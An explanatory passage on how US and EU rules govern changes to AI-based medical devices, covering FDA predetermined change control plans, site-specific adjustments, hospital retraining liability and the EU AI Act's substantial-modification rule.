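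In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

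FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

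A predetermined change control plan can allow for differences between sites. Under FDA's December 2024 guidance, manufacturers should state whether a change will apply to every copy of the device or only at certain sites, and which local conditions would justify a difference. The guidance lists support for new scanner makes and models among the changes that may be suitable for a plan. For example, a maker of mammography software could plan to set a separate threshold for each type of machine, and specify in advance how many cancer cases it will test and the minimum sensitivity it will accept.

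The guidance also limits fitting, since changes must be specific enough to test and the device must keep its intended use. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, but it treats them as more complex and suggests setting boundaries on them. A model that merges itself again for every 32 images would be hard to include in such a plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, because the device then generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded".

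The plans are for manufacturers. A hospital that chooses among settings the maker provides is using the product as sold, but one that retrains the weights is using a model the maker never tested. Some hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

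Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the United States and the European Union, has finalized principles for regulators that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk system does not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment. A hospital that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's legal duties. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a similar rule for anyone who alters a device in a way that may affect whether it meets the requirements. A European hospital that fine-tunes a commercial model could therefore become legally responsible for it as its maker, and few small hospitals could fulfil those duties.
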